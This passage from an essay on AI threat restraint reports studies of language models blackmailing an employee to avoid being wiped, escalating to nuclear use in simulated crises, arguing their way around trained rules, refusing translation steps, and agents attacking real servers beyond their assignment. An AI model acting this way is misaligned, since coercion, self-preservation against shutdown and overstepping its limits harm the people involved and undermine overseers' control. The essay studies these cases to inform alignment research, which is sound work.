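- fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer the burning threat as it would have answered the normal one
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a burning threat, translates it into the normal threat, and then answers the translation, each step in a fresh context
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating

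The error for each method was the squared difference between the model's chance of giving in to the burning threat and its original chance of giving in to the normal one, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step procedure was close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning the translator changed the overall results little. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left answers to normal threats essentially unchanged, but the simple prompt did not.

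The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, nobody made a threat but the model could stop money from burning, for example at an art event.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
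| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The researchers preferred the three-step procedure overall.

They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The three-step procedure worked badly on it, because it refused to translate so many threats that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They had adjusted the prompts beforehand because some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. No threatener took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would switch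 to burning money.

### Which design would an agent keep?

The surrogate goal is easier to make coherent than Barrington's rule. An ordinary utility function can express Alice's new goals, which are her old ones plus a dislike of spheres. With rounding, no utility function can express Barrington's rule, though a large finite dislike of punishing approximates it as long as demands stay small.

Convergence favours the surrogate goal even more clearly. A target with nearly any goal has a reason to adopt a surrogate goal, because it keeps its bargaining power and failed threats stop hurting it. A ban deprives a threatener of 8.5 per demand, so threateners with nearly any goal have a reason to get round it. But an agent whose duty score counts its own future punishments won't delete the ban, and will look for a delegate or a buyer instead. An agent may want to replace its surrogate goal with another,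 which doesn't harm its owner as long as each new goal is harmless and threateners keep up with the changes.

There is little evidence on how fragile either design is, because none of these studies gave a model the time or reasons to argue itself out of either one. More capable systems might expose a weakness in the three-step procedure. The researchers answer the translated threat in a fresh context partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in. So the procedure, like utility indifference, relies on the agent acting on something false when it decides. Barrington warns against relying on false beliefs in a capable learner, which may find evidence against them or draw further false conclusions from them. Fine-tuning the reaction itself avoids this problem.

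The two designs also change different parties. A surrogate goal changes the target, and the threatener needs no restraint because what it carries out is harmless. If every target had a surrogate goal, developers could forbid a threatener to carry out real threats but allow substitute ones, and the threatener would have little reason to get round the ban. But Baumann thinks people would find it hard to change their own goals in this way. So when an AI deals with people directly, a ban would still deprive it of everything it could gain from real threats.

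## Language models trained not to coerce

Developers already train language models not to blackmail people, so researchers can use these models to test whether trained restraint lasts. To test this directly, they would train a model not to carry out threats, record its behaviour, train it further with rewards only for results, and record its behaviour again.

The further training would have to reward coercion. In a one-off dispute, a model scores best by backing down after a refusal, so the training would need a long series of disputes that other targets can see. The algorithm that learned extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that models can learn coercion from such rewards.

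No study of this kind has turned up as of October 2026. The closest studies either measure blackmail without the later training or examine the later training without threats.

A drop in restraint would also need interpreting, because a model can coerce people for several reasons.

| Why the model coerces | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
| It never learned restraint | It coerces from the start, even in ordinary settings |
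| Its restraint failed in an unfamiliar setting | It holds back in settings like its training and coerces elsewhere |
| It reasoned its way out of restraint | It knows that the restraint applies and drops it because coercion serves its goals better |

The anti-naturalness argument predicts only the last of these. In Yudkowsky's arithmetic example, the trained exception also fails on unfamiliar sums, but it does so because the system's general method takes over. A model that coerces someone because it is imitating a thriller has not reasoned its way to coercion.

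### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests built on fictional dilemmas at work. In one, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with the chief executive's approval. It can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Models from across the industry sometimes did such things, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its attempts to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across this test and two others, in which it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

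The test measures whether a model makes a threat. It doesn't show whether the model would carry the threat out, because Kyle never gets the chance to refuse. Exposing the affair might help the model, since a discredited Kyle could find it harder to go ahead with the wipe, and in that case Schelling would call the message a warning. The test also doesn't separate unwillingness to coerce from acceptance of shutdown, since a model that had learned to accept being wiped would pass even if it were willing to threaten people for other reasons.

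Models that blackmailed Kyle often gave reasons that resemble the argument for convergence. In a typical transcript, the model seems to reason its way out of restraint. It calls blackmail an ethical grey area but goes ahead because being wiped would end its ability to serve American interests.

Kutasov and colleagues give a more mundane explanation. Anthropic trained Claude 4 against harmful behaviour almost entirely on chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when a model acts on its own through tools, it falls back on its original training text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In the test on sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, you could say either that the model never learned restraint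 in using tools or that the restraint it learned in chats failed in an unfamiliar setting.

### What retraining changed

The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Harmful choices, average of the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
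| About three times as much of the same material | 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

Training on near-copies of the tests fixed little else and did not improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Yudkowsky expects something similar from a system that has learned to answer 555 to the particular sums its teachers checked.

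The advice set did better on the broader assessment than any other training the researchers compared, although it doesn't resemble the tests, since the person in the conversation has the dilemma and the AI only talks. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training can install only local patches. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

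After the advice training, a model's reasoning about Kyle might consider five options, including blackmail. In the example Kutasov and colleagues give, the model understands that blackmail could stop the wipe, but rejects it as coercing a person for its own preservation and accepts the wipe as a legitimate decision. So a model can follow the instrumental argument for blackmail to its conclusion without acting on it, although one example doesn't show how often this happens.

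Opus 4.5 scores 0% on these tests. Blackmail has become rarer as Claude models have become more capable, the opposite of what we would expect if capability steadily eroded restraint. But Anthropic kept changing its training to reduce blackmail, so the trend doesn't show what would have happened without those changes. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that recent models mostly comply with shutdown instructions when given a way to check who is asking, though none did so in every situation.

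### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulations in which the other side could answer a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in total, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and what they would do if provoked. At the same time, each privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

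At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats. The closest measure of whether the models followed through compares what each side announced with what it then did.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
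|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| Did roughly what it announced | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Did something milder | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Did something harsher | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |

GPT-5.2 made most of the threats, and Payne found that it consistently failed to carry them out. It still had the highest match rate because it usually announced restrained moves and then made them. In games without a deadline, it came close to threat restraint, threatening often but seldom following through. Its opponents noticed this, and it lost all four of those games against other models.

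When games ended on a fixed turn and victory went to whoever held more territory, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight, compared with 17% of its games without a deadline. The deadline made losing final, which removed GPT-5.2's reason to hold back, whereas a known last round removes the reason to fight in Selten's chain-store example. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

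Of all the evidence on threats, this comes closest to showing a model reasoning its way out of restraint. It may show only that GPT-5.2 has a strong reluctance that high enough stakes outweigh, as a large enough demand outweighs A's dislike of punishing. GPT-5.2 still confined its strikes to military targets. It never chose all-out nuclear war, as Gemini once did, although random accidents in the simulation twice escalated GPT-5.2's choice to that.

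Payne suspects the reluctance comes from training on human ratings, which reward mild and diplomatic answers, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He tested only the released version of each model, so the games can't show whether later training weakened anything.

The game's design limits what we can conclude from it about threats. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, so carrying out a threat was often worthwhile in itself. Threats of a strategic strike counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Some briefings encouraged aggression, and one told the leaders that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

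Payne sees striking parallels between the newer models' behaviour in the nuclear games and that of earlier models in his study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that study, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this proved catastrophic for them, while Gemini exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. Such dispositions can apparently persist across generations, though each company may simply be training them into each new model.

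### Later training that pulls the other way

The evidence is mixed on whether trained character survives further training, and it comes from studies of rules other than a ban on carrying out threats. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had learned from documents about the constitution. The improvements lasted and even grew. But the training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the restraint. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

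*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports what happens to safety training when later training partly conflicts with it. Benjamin Plaut trained four open models to act safely in simulated tasks, for example by checking a patient's records before changing a dose. He then trained them to be as helpful as possible, with no credit for safety. On average they kept 84% of the gains in safety, meaning that their safety scores were 84% of the way from those of models trained only for helpfulness to those of models trained only for safety.

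Plaut's method trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts and penalizes it for moving far from its starting point, which here was the safety-trained version. Reinforcement learning on results may not keep a model as close to its starting point. The helpfulness training also did not specifically reward unsafe acts.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded rule-breaking directly. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the original model, which had no constitution, gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models with a constitution. By the end, the two rates were about the same. When the researchers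 also rewarded the models for following the constitution on other requests, the models gave harmful answers to 65% at the end of training. Leaving out the rule against harm made little difference to how much the constitution delayed harmful answers, so that rule seems to have contributed little.

The rule did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. A model with a rule against carrying out threats could similarly argue that its punishment is only a warning, or the ordinary recovery of a debt. Even people find these distinctions hard to draw, so the model would have many opportunities to argue this way.

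I don't think this is the erosion that Yudkowsky predicts, even though the models appear to reason their way out of the rule. The researchers rewarded the models for breaking it, whereas his argument implies that a model would drop the rule even if nobody rewarded the violation itself. The original model also reached about the same rate of harmful answers while making far fewer excuses. So the models probably learned the behaviour from the rewards and picked up the excuses along with it.

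Training that contradicts a rule doesn't always remove the rule's effect on other tasks. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on those tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the training.

It is also unclear whether giving a model reasons for a rule makes the rule last longer. Kutasov and colleagues found that good reasons mattered more than good examples. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution of bare rules with one that derived the rules from American interests, and found little difference once training rewarded the opposite behavior. But American interests may be a poor basis for a rule against harm, and the contrary training often weakened the model's pro-American preference too.

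Two studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite come closer to testing whether trained restraint would last, because the later training aimed at capability and didn't reward breaking the rules. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals developers didn't intend, weakened only slightly. Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that some effects of earlier alignment training washed out. Neither result settles what would happen to a rule that lowers the model's score every time it applies.

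Khursheed and colleagues also mention two real incidents of hacking. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The OpenAI agents' behavior is closer to what the anti-naturalness argument predicts, because they broke a rule they knew applied, whereas the Claude model avoided its rule by wrongly treating the targets as simulated.

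### Would competition wash restraint out?

Even if restraint survives training at one company, customers may prefer an AI without it. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* raises this objection about AI character in general. Companies need profits and satisfied users, and armies may want systems that never refuse, so competition may leave developers a narrow range of characters to choose from. Users can also override a system's character by dividing up a task, changing its instructions or retraining it.

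Forethought accepts that these pressures narrow the range but argues that they don't determine the outcome. Companies with quite different cultures succeed side by side, and during very fast progress the market may not have time to eliminate choices that make only a small difference to profits. Some good dispositions also put a company at almost no disadvantage because they matter only in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis.

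Whether this reply covers threat restraint depends on the AI's job. An assistant that drafts letters will seldom have to decide whether to carry out a threat after someone refuses its demand, so its developer loses almost nothing by training it to back down. An agent that negotiates all day loses more than the small difference Forethought has in mind, because on every demand it gives up what it could gain if it were known to carry out its threats.

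Forethought adds that early choices can shape later ones. If people get used to AIs with ethical commitments, they may be horrified by one that helps with unethical behaviour, and companies will build AIs to meet that expectation. A norm against extortion seems a good candidate, since most people already object to it. A norm against deterrence is harder to establish, because a customer whose suppliers cheat may want an agent that punishes them.

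Governments will make their own demands once AI systems matter to their security, and Forethought suggests negotiating these demands early and agreeing on verifiable rules for how each side's systems behave. Rivals have a reason to agree to a mutual ban on threats if they threaten each other equally often, since even occasional refusals leave both worse off than if neither made threats. A side that adopts the ban alone still loses when the other threatens it.
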